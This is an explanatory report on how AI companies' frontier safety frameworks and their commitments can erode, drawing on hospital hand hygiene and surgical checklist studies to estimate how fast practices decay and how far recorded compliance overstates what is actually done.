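# Predicting and preventing the erosion of AI companies' safety commitments

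## What are AI companies' safety commitments, and what does it mean for one to erode?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks address catastrophic dangers, such as help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. Most of the promises in them began as voluntary, although the European Union and California now attach some legal duties to them.

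A framework consists of many separate commitments. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers rewrite these documents, Zhu (2026) counts as a commitment any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". The definition is deliberately broad because a company can weaken a commitment considerably without deleting it.

### One commitment from start to finish

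The typical commitment is an if-then promise. If a model can do X, the company will hold it back until protections Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through one example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

The "if" is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In Karnofsky's example a model reaches the threshold when it can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Real frameworks use similar language. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, is meaningful help to a "novice" in creating a known threat, compared with what the tools of 2021 already offered.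 (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

The company runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. Ideally, it would give determined non-experts the model, some money and basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use approximations. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or have a human expert play a future model over chat to learn which steps people most need help with. When Karnofsky wrote, they most often asked the model questions about chemistry and biology.

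These question tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably nowhere near the threshold. If a model does well, the company has to judge whether it has crossed the threshold. Testers have to make a serious effort to get the model's best performance (the field calls this elicitation), because a badly prompted model can look safer than it is. The company can also leave a buffer, so that the "then" part starts when a model gets close to the threshold.

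In the Carnegie example, the "then" part sets two requirements. The company may deploy the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting the dangerous advice. It can train the model to refuse, monitor requests, and hire a "red team" to try to get past these safeguards. It must also protect the model's weights (its learned numbers), since anyone who steals them can undo the refusal training. If the company can't meet both requirements, it should not deploy or even store the model until it can. In practice, that probably means pausing development earlier, at the first warning signs.

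The frameworks also cover governance: who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, who checks that decision, and how the company may amend the rules. METR sorted the contents of twelve companies' frameworks into nine common elements and updated its counts between its March and December 2025 editions.

| Element | What the company undertakes | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | Frameworks with it, December 2025 |
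|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that call for new protections | 9 | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protect the weights from theft | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Prevent misuse of the released model | 11 | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Withhold a model if safeguards are not ready | 8 | 9 |
| Halting development | Stop building it if safeguards are not ready | 7 | 8 |
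| Full elicitation | Test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | Say when and how often to test | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Set up internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| Updating the policy | Say how the framework itself will change | 12 | 12 |

All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, while only eight provide for stopping development. These counts record whether a provision exists, not how strong it is. METR credits both Meta and xAI with capability thresholds, but Meta writes that at the critical level "we will stop development", whereas xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A company can weaken a commitment considerably and still be counted as having it, so checking for erosion requires reading the wording.

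### Where the promises came from

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), includes promises to test systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased weights. Eight more companies signed up that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on 19 September, was the first framework, since the White House commitments did not amount to one. A week later METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described and recommended the general model, but predicted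 that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, METR had listed twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

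### Adopting a practice and sustaining it

A company that publishes a safety framework may no longer be following it two years and several models later. Health researchers study the equivalent problem in medicine through implementation science, which examines how real organisations take up and keep up proven practices. The field distinguishes between adoption, when a hospital starts using a practice, and sustainment, when it goes on using the practice after the programme that introduced it has ended. *Do the Expert Recommendations for Implementing Change (ERIC) strategies adequately address sustainment?* (Nathan, Powell and colleagues, 2022) describes how adoption can succeed and sustainment still fail if outside researchers deliver a new programme themselves and nobody plans for who will do the work once the research money runs out.

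A second useful term from the field is fidelity, which means how closely people follow the protocol. A hospital can sustain a practice with low fidelity, for example if the surgical team still uses the checklist at every operation but reads out only three of its items. Nathan and colleagues include adapting a practice to local needs among their recommended strategies, provided that somebody has first worked out which parts must stay fixed, so perfect fidelity isn't the goal.

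Nathan and colleagues examined whether a standard list of 73 strategies for getting practices into use also covered keeping them in use. It mostly did, with small changes of wording. Written commitments were one of the few areas where they had to add something new. The original strategy was for organisers to obtain these commitments from key partners. Nathan and colleagues added that someone should later check whether the partners are upholding them and ask whether new ones are needed.

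### Three ways for a commitment to erode

In this report, a commitment erodes when it requires less, or the company carries it out less fully, and no equivalent protection replaces what was lost. Replacing a poor test with a better one is therefore not erosion. Change is legitimate in itself, and the companies announced it from the start. Anthropic described its first policy as a framework "that will evolve over time", and the Seoul text allows approaches to change so long as the signatories publish their reasons.

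**Weakening of the text** is erosion by rewriting, removing or loosening the written commitment. For example, a hospital might require staff to clean their hands before and after touching any patient, then reissue the policy without the word "after". Even if every nurse follows the new version in full, patients have lost some protection. For frontier frameworks, Zhu calls a change material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, what the company must disclose, or the consequence that follows. A small example of a change in scope comes from OpenAI, whose framework covered persuasion and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in METR's March 2025 edition. By December, with a second version of the framework in force, METR's entry for OpenAI listed biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement,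 but no longer persuasion or radiological and nuclear weapons. This change narrowed the text, but whether it is also erosion depends on whether OpenAI covers the dropped risks equally well by some other means.

**Lapse in practice** is erosion through failure to do what the current text says. The hospital's policy stays the same, but staff on a busy night shift walk past the hand gel. The equivalent at an AI company would be releasing a model with its tests unfinished when the company's framework requires testing before every release. There is a milder case on the public record. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, which included a promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what companies have issued, lists all four as not having published one. This is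 strictly a failure of adoption, since the companies never started the practice, but it involves the same gap between text and conduct.

**Compliance on paper** is erosion in which somebody records a step as done although people skipped it or left out its substance. Before the first incision, a surgical team is supposed to stop and confirm the patient, the site and the procedure aloud. If a nurse ticks the boxes while the surgeon is still scrubbing and nobody speaks, the hospital's records still show a completed checklist. The AI example is a loophole rather than an incident. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a clause under which a company halts development if it has not specified safeguards for its most dangerous threshold. The paper gave the clause half marks because the company has only to specify the safeguards, not prove them sufficient. A company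 could meet the requirement by writing and filing a document, then carry on with protections that don't work.

The three forms call for different kinds of evidence. Anyone can find a weakening of the text by comparing two versions of a framework, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions for Anthropic alone. To find a lapse, an observer needs to know what the company did and when. Compliance on paper is harder still to detect, because the company's own records are in doubt and somebody has to check them against an independent observation. Outsiders are therefore likely to know most about the rewriting of commitments and least about compliance on paper, whichever is more common.

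### Why hospitals might be a guide

Outside evidence on what AI companies do is scarce. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), few people have assessed whether companies comply with their own frameworks because most of the frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists. The available evidence suggests that compliance is uneven. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research on previous voluntary commitments in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Weight security was in the White House commitments of 2023 and is in eleven of the twelve frameworks, so a promise's appearance in many documents can be weak evidence that companies keep it.

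Hospital researchers have followed staff for years after a campaign ended, measured the same behaviour repeatedly, and run trials in which only some wards received a remedy. The record on AI companies lacks this kind of evidence. The hospital studies make it possible to examine how fast a practice fades, how much official figures overstate how well it is followed, and what slows the decline. The evidence on what slows the decline is weaker. Nathan and colleagues cite a 2019 review of public health programmes that found only six studies of deliberate attempts to sustain a practice, too few to show that any one strategy worked.

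Safety practices at AI companies may weaken in roughly the same way as hospital ward routines, and for roughly the same reasons, once the summit or scare that prompted them has passed. This is a hypothesis, and there are obvious reasons to doubt it. For example, an AI company can rewrite its own safety framework, while a nurse who skips handwashing can't change the hand hygiene policy. If the hypothesis is right, though, some of the erosion should be predictable, and the hospital studies give a first estimate of its speed.

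## How fast does hand hygiene compliance fall after a hospital campaign?

Hand hygiene compliance often starts to fall within a year or two of a campaign, and after several years it is sometimes close to its level before the campaign. Some hospitals still had most of their improvement a year later, while others lost nearly all of it within months.

Hand hygiene compliance is the number of times staff cleaned their hands divided by the number of times they should have. The World Health Organization lists five such occasions: before touching a patient, before a clean or sterile procedure, after possible contact with body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the patient's surroundings. Observers use a checklist to measure compliance on the ward, or electronic sensors estimate it from staff movements and the use of soap and handrub dispensers.

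### Retained gain

A ten-point fall is a disaster for a hospital that had gained 12 points and a modest loss for one that had gained 50. Retained gain allows for this by measuring how much of the initial improvement is still there at follow-up:

retained gain = (follow-up − baseline) ÷ (peak − baseline)

One set of awareness campaigns raised hand hygiene compliance from 28.1% to 42.5%, but it later fell to 36.4%. That left 8.3 points of the original 14.4-point gain, a retained gain of 58%. A retained gain of 100% means that nothing was lost, 0% means that compliance is back where it started, and a negative figure means that it is lower than before the campaign.

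Retained gain depends heavily on which reading is used as the peak. If researchers take the highest of several readings, that reading was probably a little high by chance, so some of the measured decline would appear even if compliance had not changed. Retained gain also ignores the level of compliance. A hospital that goes from 90% to 96% and back to 93% has kept only half its gain, but its patients are much safer than those in a hospital that went from 20% to 50% and stayed there.

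### After a training programme

The largest loss was in Jakarta. *A multifaceted hand hygiene improvement program on the intensive care units* (Saharman, Aoulad Fares and colleagues, 2019) covers two units with 21 beds in total at Indonesia's largest hospital. In May and June 2014, observers who gave staff a false reason for being there recorded compliance of 27%. Over the next two months the researchers gave lessons, put up posters, held group interviews and showed staff their own results. Compliance rose to 77% in September, but between February and April 2017 it was 33%, so only 6 of the 50 points gained (12%) remained. The paper calls this a three-year follow-up, although its dates put it at about two and a half years.

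In the published counts, nurses' compliance rose from 30% to 83% and then fell to 38%, while doctors' rose from 19% to 62% and then fell to 16%. Nurses kept almost half of their improvement in cleaning their hands after touching a patient (49% to 93%, then 70%), but none of it after touching the patient's surroundings (15% to 80%, then 15%). Compliance after contact with body fluids was high throughout, which Saharman and colleagues attribute to staff protecting themselves.

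The 77% probably overstates the programme's effect. Staff were still getting individual feedback that September, and the hospital appointed role models to encourage their colleagues in the same month, so the researchers measured compliance partly during the campaign. The observers also changed, from two people trained in Rotterdam in September to local doctors in 2017. Neither problem is likely to explain a 44-point fall, but both could have exaggerated it. The researchers suspect that compliance fell partly because the hospital kept using a medicated soap that dried people's skin and couldn't afford moisturiser.

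The Jakarta study has only one reading after the peak, so it doesn't show whether the gain disappeared in three months or thirty. *Effectiveness over time of a multimodal intervention to improve compliance* (Baccolini, D'Egidio and colleagues, 2019) followed the decline more closely, with 12,853 observations over 18 months in one intensive care unit in Rome. In May 2017, six months into the study, staff attended a two-hour session on how infections spread, which included evidence of bacteria spreading on their own ward and feedback on their compliance.

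Compliance was 41.9% in the first quarter of the study and 46.8% in the second. After the training it was 62.1%, then 69.0%, 66.0% and 63.5%. By the end, the unit had kept 80% of its peak improvement over the first quarter. Compliance with most of the individual practices began to decline between six and twelve months after the training, so Baccolini and colleagues recommend repeating it within a year.

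Those percentages include the correct use of gloves and gowns, which held up better than hand hygiene. For hand hygiene alone, the odds of compliance (the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying) were 4.4 times the first-quarter level at their peak and 2.5 times in the final quarter, after adjustment for factors such as profession and shift. However, the overall decline of about 2% a month in the last seven months was not statistically significant. The unit might have been returning to its old habits or settling at a new level somewhat below the peak.

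Compliance can also fall while auditing continues. *Hand Hygiene Auditing* (Ganesan, Sundaramurthy and colleagues, 2022) reports three years of audits at a hospital in Madurai, India, where infection control nurses corrected staff on the spot. The share of occasions on which staff completed every step for the full recommended time rose from 34.8% in April 2017 to 63.5% in March 2018. The paper then reports a low of 22.5% in October 2019 and a recovery to 45.1% by March 2020. This is weak evidence, because from July 2018 the percentages don't match the counts printed beside them. The counts for October 2019 give 45%, and those for most of the later months give roughly 40% to 50%. The audit had also grown from five units to sixteen areas. Compliance probably fell from its 2018 peak, but it may not have fallen as low as 22.5%.

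### After the meetings stop, or the emergency passes

Compliance on a Danish surgical ward fell after managers stopped discussing it with staff. Stangerup, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Hand hygiene compliance of healthcare workers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed 53 nurses and 19 doctors. Sensors in their name badges and on the handrub dispensers recorded about 700 hand hygiene opportunities per person per month. Until April 2019, the head nurse or the hygiene coordinator presented the ward's results at biweekly meetings, and compliance averaged 58% over the last four months of these meetings. The researchers then switched the sensors off for six months. After they switched them back on, compliance was 46% from November 2019 to March 2020. The ward then closed because of the pandemic, and after it reopened, compliance averaged 34% from October to December 2020.

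Stangerup and colleagues give no baseline because the ward's programme was already running when their study began. Infection Control Today's *study providers see the light and hand hygiene improves* reports starting levels from the earlier trial. Doctors' compliance was 16% in patient rooms and 24% elsewhere, and nurses' was 27% in patient rooms and 39% elsewhere. If the ward's overall compliance began at around 30%, it had kept 57% of its gain at the first follow-up and 14% at the second. Both estimates are rough, partly because the earlier trial covered only 26 nurses and 10 doctors.

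The last reading may also be too low, because the ward put out extra bottles of handrub without sensors during the pandemic. The extra bottles don't explain the earlier drop to 46%, most of which came before the virus reached Denmark. The paper concludes that hospitals need continuous monitoring, but one of its lead researchers worked for the company that developed the sensors.

Stangerup's team had expected the pandemic to improve hand hygiene, but compliance rose only briefly, in March and December 2020, and never returned to its level during the feedback period. The pandemic had a much larger effect in Ontario, but it didn't last there either. Williams, Muller and colleagues (2021) used dispenser sensors to measure compliance in 56 units of 13 hospitals (*Sustainability of Improvements to Hand Hygiene Performance Throughout the COVID-19 Pandemic*). Compliance climbed to almost 80% just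 before the first wave and stayed above 70% through its peak, but the median from July 2020 to May 2021 was 49%.

During the second and third waves, compliance reached at most 51%, which Williams and colleagues describe as only marginally above the level before the pandemic. That puts the baseline at around 50%, so almost none of the nearly 30-point gain remained. Half of the readings after June 2020 fell between 47% and 50%. This narrow range suggests that the drop was mostly over by that summer and that compliance then stayed flat. The units still received weekly figures, but staff no longer discussed them regularly. The researchers think compliance fell because staff had become less afraid of treating COVID patients.

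Handrub use at a Warsaw hospital followed a similar pattern over a longer period. *Changes in Alcohol-Based Handrub Usage Among Hospital Staff* (Waligóra, Tobolewska-Kielar and Kielar, 2026) reports that use on a surgical ward rose from 40 mL per patient per day in 2019 to 320 mL in 2020, then fell to 55.9 mL by 2022 and 40.5 mL in 2024. Staff still took a yearly training course with a test, and every bed had a dispenser, but nobody observed staff or gave them feedback.

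However, handrub volume is a poor measure of compliance. An earlier audit at the hospital had found initial compliance of 49%, so compliance can't have risen eightfold as handrub use did. Some of the extra handrub must have gone to larger doses, additional rubs or waste. Across the whole hospital, consumption rose from 36.4 to 49.6 mL between 2022 and 2024, but neither that trend nor the surgical ward's decline was statistically significant.

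At the same hospital, most of one gain lasted for at least a year. Audits found that compliance rose from 49% to 81% after a training programme and was still 77% a year later.

| Setting | Baseline | Peak | Follow-up | Time since peak or end of programme | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta, two intensive care units (Saharman and colleagues) | 27% | 77% | 33% | about 2.5 years | 12% |
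| Rome, one intensive care unit, including gloves and gowns (Baccolini and colleagues) | 41.9% | 69.0% | 63.5% | 6 months | 80% |
| Denmark, first follow-up (Stangerup and colleagues) | about 30% (estimate) | 58% | 46% | 6–11 months | about 57% |
| Denmark, second follow-up (Stangerup and colleagues) | about 30% (estimate) | 58% | 34% | 17–20 months | about 14% |
| Ontario, 56 units (Williams and colleagues) | about 50% (inferred) | almost 80% | 49% | from a few months to over a year | about 0% |
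| Warsaw, hospital audits (Waligóra and colleagues) | 49% | 81% | 77% | 1 year | 88% |
| Warsaw, surgical ward handrub (Waligóra and colleagues) | 40 mL | 320 mL | 40.5 mL | 4 years | 0% |

If we assume that a gain decays at a constant proportional rate, we can measure the speed of decline by its half-life, the time taken to lose half the gain. The half-life is the elapsed time multiplied by ln 2 and divided by ln(1 ÷ fraction of the gain retained). This gives about 10 months for Jakarta, 18 months for Rome and five years for the Warsaw audits. The assumption is crude, and it clearly fails for Ontario, where compliance dropped fast and then levelled off. The half-lives also vary too widely to give a single rate that could be applied to AI companies. The table suggests that compliance can look reassuring at a six- or twelve-month follow-up even when most of the eventual loss is still to come.

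### Seventy-one units with electronic badges

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) has the largest data set, which covers 71 units in 42 American hospitals and more than 20 million occasions for hand hygiene between February 2010 and August 2013. Caregivers wore radio badges that recorded when they entered a patient's room and whether they used a dispenser. Managers could see each person's record. The researchers never visited the hospitals and worked from data supplied by Proventix, the company that sold the system.

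The units started using badges at different times over three years, which makes this study more informative than the others. At most points, some units had individual monitoring and others didn't yet. A flu outbreak or a national campaign should affect both groups, so a rise in handwashing that appears in each unit when it switches on its badges is more likely to come from the badges. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, workers who did not get a badge didn't change their habits, which also points to the badges as the cause.

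Compliance rose sharply on average when monitoring began and kept rising for nearly two years, peaking at month 20 according to UCLA Anderson Review. By the end of the third year, dispenser use had fallen back to its level in the first month of monitoring, so the units had kept only the initial jump. The researchers calculated that at this rate it would take ten years to return to the level before monitoring, though that is a long extrapolation from three and a half years of data.

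The late decline is also estimated from fewer hospitals than the headline total. Data collection ended in August 2013, so only units that started by about the end of 2011 could reach month 20, and only those that started in 2010 could provide data after three years. If these early adopters were unusual, for example because they had bought a first version of the technology, the decline might not be typical. Changes in compliance also varied widely around the average. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) reports that 55 of the 71 sites improved, the best of them by 180%. In the final version of their paper, Staats and colleagues found larger benefits in units that had higher compliance before the badges arrived.

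#### When the badges came off

Staats and colleagues found that when some units stopped using badges to monitor individuals, handwashing fell below its level from before the badges. They could measure this because those units left the counters on their dispensers running. The drop suggests that monitoring had not created a habit, which should have kept handwashing above its old level.

This result comes from only nine units, according to Staats and colleagues' 2015 summary, though RFID Journal says twelve units at nine hospitals. The units were also not chosen at random. They typically stopped after about a year, when the budget ran out, and a hospital that is short of money may have other problems that affect handwashing, such as too few nurses.

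The size of the drop is also unclear. UCLA Anderson Review reports that these units went from 35 dispenser uses per bed per day before the study to 28.4 after monitoring stopped, a fall of almost a fifth. But it also gives 28.4 as the average just before monitoring began, when use jumped to 46. This could be a coincidence, but a mistake in the summary seems more likely. RFID Journal instead reports compliance rates of about 46% before the badges and 44% after their removal. Those rates would still mean that the improvement had disappeared completely, but a two-point difference across nine or twelve units is weak evidence that monitoring left hospitals worse off than before.

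The researchers attribute the drop to crowding out. A nurse who used to wash her hands for her patients' sake starts doing it because her manager is checking. When the checking stops, that reason disappears and the original one does not automatically return. In Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, says that they lacked the data to examine the psychology directly. RFID Journal also mentions a simpler possibility, that staff may have taken the removal of the badges as a sign that management no longer cared. If so, their motives never changed, and a clear message from the hospital's leaders might have prevented the drop. The dispenser counts are consistent with both explanations.

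### Where the gains lasted

Compliance doesn't always fall. *Sustainability of a well-established hand hygiene program during the coronavirus disease 2019* reports compliance of 96.6% in 2019 and 96.7% in 2020 at UNC Medical Center in North Carolina. Compliance rose slightly in the spring of 2020 and fell to 95.1% in the last three months of the year, but these changes were much smaller than the swings in Ontario. Observers gave feedback in about 60% of their observations in both years. The figures come from the hospital's own programme, and such figures can be too high when staff know they are being watched.

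Waligóra and colleagues also cite a Finnish hospital that kept up its improvement for six years with easily available handrub, regular observation and immediate feedback. They contrast this with their own hospital in Warsaw, which had handrub and training but no observation or feedback. That difference may well explain the results, but the two hospitals differ in many other ways, and randomised trials are a better test of what sustains compliance.

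### What one hospital's figures cannot show

Apart from the badge study and Ontario, these results mostly come from measuring one hospital before and after a programme, which can't show what would have happened without the programme. Saharman and colleagues describe a trial in Malang, another Indonesian city, in which compliance rose from 24% to 44% on a children's ward and from 5% to 19% on an internal medicine ward. On the control ward, which received no programme, it rose from 10% to 21%. A before-and-after study of either of the first two wards would have made the whole increase look like an effect of the programme. In Rome, too, compliance rose by five points before the training, probably because staff knew they were being observed.

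The same problem affects the decline. If a new manager, a staff shortage or a change of observer coincides with the end of a campaign, the campaign's effect will seem to have worn off. Sometimes the campaign produced no real gain. *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance* reports that hidden cameras in an intensive care unit recorded compliance of 41.5% before a feedback programme and 42% afterwards. While a nurse was openly observing, compliance was about 64%, whether or not she gave feedback. The formula gives a retained gain of roughly 2%, but staff probably just washed their hands more while she was in the room.

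If compliance really did fall in the Jakarta and Rome studies, the people who took the training may have gone back to their old habits, or they may have left and been replaced by people who never took it. The researchers couldn't tell which because their records were anonymous, so they couldn't follow individuals from one period to the next. A refresher course for existing staff might help in the first case, but in the second the hospital would do better to train people when they arrive.

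## How far do recorded figures overstate what is done?

The hand hygiene figures came from people or sensors watching the ward. For the surgical safety checklist, hospitals often rely on forms that their own staff fill in, and such forms can be almost worthless as evidence of what happened. At a hospital in Adelaide, the patient notes showed 100% compliance with the checklist. When observers watched the operations, they found 3.5%, as Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) report in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*

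### What the checklist asks for

The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points.

- Sign In comes before the anaesthetic. The nurse and the anaesthetist, at least, confirm the patient's identity, the procedure, the site and the patient's consent. They also check for allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding.
- Time Out comes just before the first incision and involves everyone in the room. They introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient, site and procedure again, and discuss what could go wrong. They also check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the last hour.
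- Sign Out comes before the patient leaves the room. The nurse confirms that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete and that any specimen has the right label, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

An early study, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), compared 3,733 patients before the checklist with 3,955 after it, at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

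Even in this pilot, with a full-time data collector at every hospital, teams often missed steps. The researchers tracked six safety measures, including the antibiotics and the sponge count. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to only 56.7%.

Changes in complications at individual hospitals didn't closely match changes in that score. At one hospital, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% although no patient received all six measures in either period. Correct use of antibiotics there rose from 30% to 96%, an improvement the score didn't reflect. At another, about 94% of patients received all six measures in both periods, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings may have helped, but Haynes and colleagues couldn't measure how often these happened. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

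### One hundred per cent on paper

The 100% figure from Adelaide came from a retrospective audit of patient notes, and the 3.5% figure came from auditors watching in the operating theatre. Brown and colleagues then tried to raise observed compliance. They replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education and marketing campaign across the professions, coached staff, and adjusted the process in response to staff comments. Over four rounds of changes and five observed audits, compliance rose to 63%.

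The changes overlapped, so the project can't show which of them mattered. The laminated form may have, because a reusable card is meant to be read from, rather than filled in for the file. The 63% is probably somewhat too high, since staff the project had just trained may have made a special effort in front of its auditors.

Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada. Several said that staff marked the checklist as complete when it wasn't. One surgeon said that nurses lean towards ticking the box because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation went ahead. Another said, "If some part of the checklist were done then it's considered complete."

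False records don't require much dishonesty. The form has a space for "complete" but often none for which items the team discussed or who was present, and the nurse who fills it in faces the consequences of an honest "no". These accounts come from volunteers, and only 22 of the 607 doctors the researchers invited took part. They can show how a false record comes about, but not how common false records are.

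### Started but not finished

Adelaide is an extreme case. Habtie (2025) pooled 13 studies from around the world and estimated compliance at 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 85%. Completeness, meaning how fully teams went through the list, was only 51% in the eight studies that assessed it. An earlier review, *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, similarly found that teams in most studies started the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but that completion rates ranged from 28% to 85%. In the study with the 85% rate, direct observation showed that the completed checklists were only 54% accurate.

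Habtie's 73% is a poor guide to any particular hospital. The individual studies range from 40% to 100%, almost all of that variation reflects real differences between them rather than chance, and there are signs of publication bias. The studies also measured different things, and one of the 100% results came from asking staff whether they "always or mostly" complied. Nearly half of the 17,867 cases came from Switzerland, where *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022) used data that the hospitals reported about themselves. However, the three studies that Habtie classes as using real-time data collection found 42%, 85% and 100%, so that method did not always produce low figures.

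### A pilot hospital and its neighbour

Two large teaching hospitals in Auckland that hire from the same pool of staff offer a better comparison. One had taken part in the WHO pilot, with seminars from the lead researchers and a study nurse regularly in the operating theatre. The other had adopted the checklist on its own in 2010, with some staff seminars but no research audit. For *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, Hannam, Glass and colleagues sent two trained medical students to watch about 100 operations at each hospital. The students counted an item only if somebody said it aloud as part of the checklist.

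| Stage | Pilot hospital (Hannam and colleagues) | Neighbouring hospital (Hannam and colleagues) | Pooled studies (Habtie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign In | 96% | 31% | 76% |
| Time Out | 99% | 48% | 61% |
| Sign Out | 22% | 9% | 62% |

These percentages measure how often teams carried out each stage at all. When the pilot hospital's teams did a Sign In, they covered only 59% of its items on average, compared with 69% at the neighbouring hospital.

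The pilot hospital had used the checklist for five years and the neighbour for two, but the researchers doubt that extra practice explains the difference, since in their experience enthusiasm fades with time. Most of the operations they watched at the neighbour were unplanned, but none was an emergency, and compliance at the pilot hospital was similar for planned and unplanned operations. The intensive launch is a plausible cause, but with only two hospitals there could be others. A hospital that adopts only the checklist can't assume it will get the pilot's results.

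#### Why Sign Out is the weakest stage

Sign Out was rare at both hospitals, and the earlier review found rates of 2% to 47% across its studies. The 2% came from the Auckland pilot hospital in 2010. When researchers presented that figure at a staff forum, people agreed that Sign Out, unlike the other stages, had no clear link to an event everyone would recognise. Time Out has an obvious cue, because the surgeon is about to cut. At the end of an operation, nobody was sure when to start Sign Out, so staff often didn't do it. People also leave, as a nurse told Gagliardi and colleagues: "They trickle out with the debriefing."

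The hospital responded by tying Sign Out to the first count of swabs and instruments. Compliance rose from 2% to 22% in about a year, so the clear cue probably helped but was far from enough. In Habtie's pooled estimate, compliance was about the same for Sign Out (62%) and Time Out (61%). Those studies mix self-reports, records and observation, which may hide the weakness of Sign Out, because staff can tick it as easily as any other step even if they skipped it.

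### In and out of the auditor's sight

Direct observation can also inflate compliance, as the hidden-camera study of hand hygiene suggested. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, and other hand hygiene studies have measured its size.

In São Paulo, researchers installed sensors in two rooms of an intensive care unit (*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*). The sensors recorded hand hygiene compliance of 70.6% while a human observer was present and 40.3% with no observer there, the latter over more than 26,000 opportunities. Sensors produced both figures, so the gap isn't just a difference between human and electronic measurement. But the sensors ran around the clock, and if staff clean their hands less at night, that explains some of the 30-point gap.

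*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* describes a larger comparison at a teaching hospital that used both open and secret observers for 15 months. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, time and location. Hand hygiene compliance was 78% when the observers were open and 55% when they were secret. Most of the open observers were nurses and most of the secret ones were medical students, so part of the gap might come from differences in how they judged compliance.

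The effect also varied between groups. It was 30 percentage points for nurses but 11 for doctors, and 41 points in outpatient clinics but 11 in intensive care. An open audit can therefore distort comparisons between groups as well as the figure for each group. If nurses and doctors behaved identically when alone, the nurses would still score 19 points higher in this audit.

It is hard to keep audits secret. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection specialist recalls a nurse going into a room during a ward round to warn colleagues, "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands." When hospitals recruited students as auditors, staff didn't recognise them for the first month or so, but then worked out what they were doing.

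If the same bias affects surgical teams, observed checklist figures are closer to an upper limit than to a true average. The real figure in Adelaide may have been even lower than 3.5%. Hannam and colleagues tried to limit this bias by having their observers attend mainly as ordinary medical students.

### Does a partly completed checklist still protect patients?

The available evidence suggests that completing only part of a checklist is much less useful than completing all of it. *Surgical checklist implementation project* (Mayer, Sevdalis and Rout, 2016) followed five hospitals after England's National Health Service made the surgical checklist compulsory. The odds of a complication were more than 40% lower when teams completed the whole checklist, but partial completion brought no benefit. Teams completed the whole checklist in only 62% of operations. Low-risk patients did not seem to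 benefit even from full completion.

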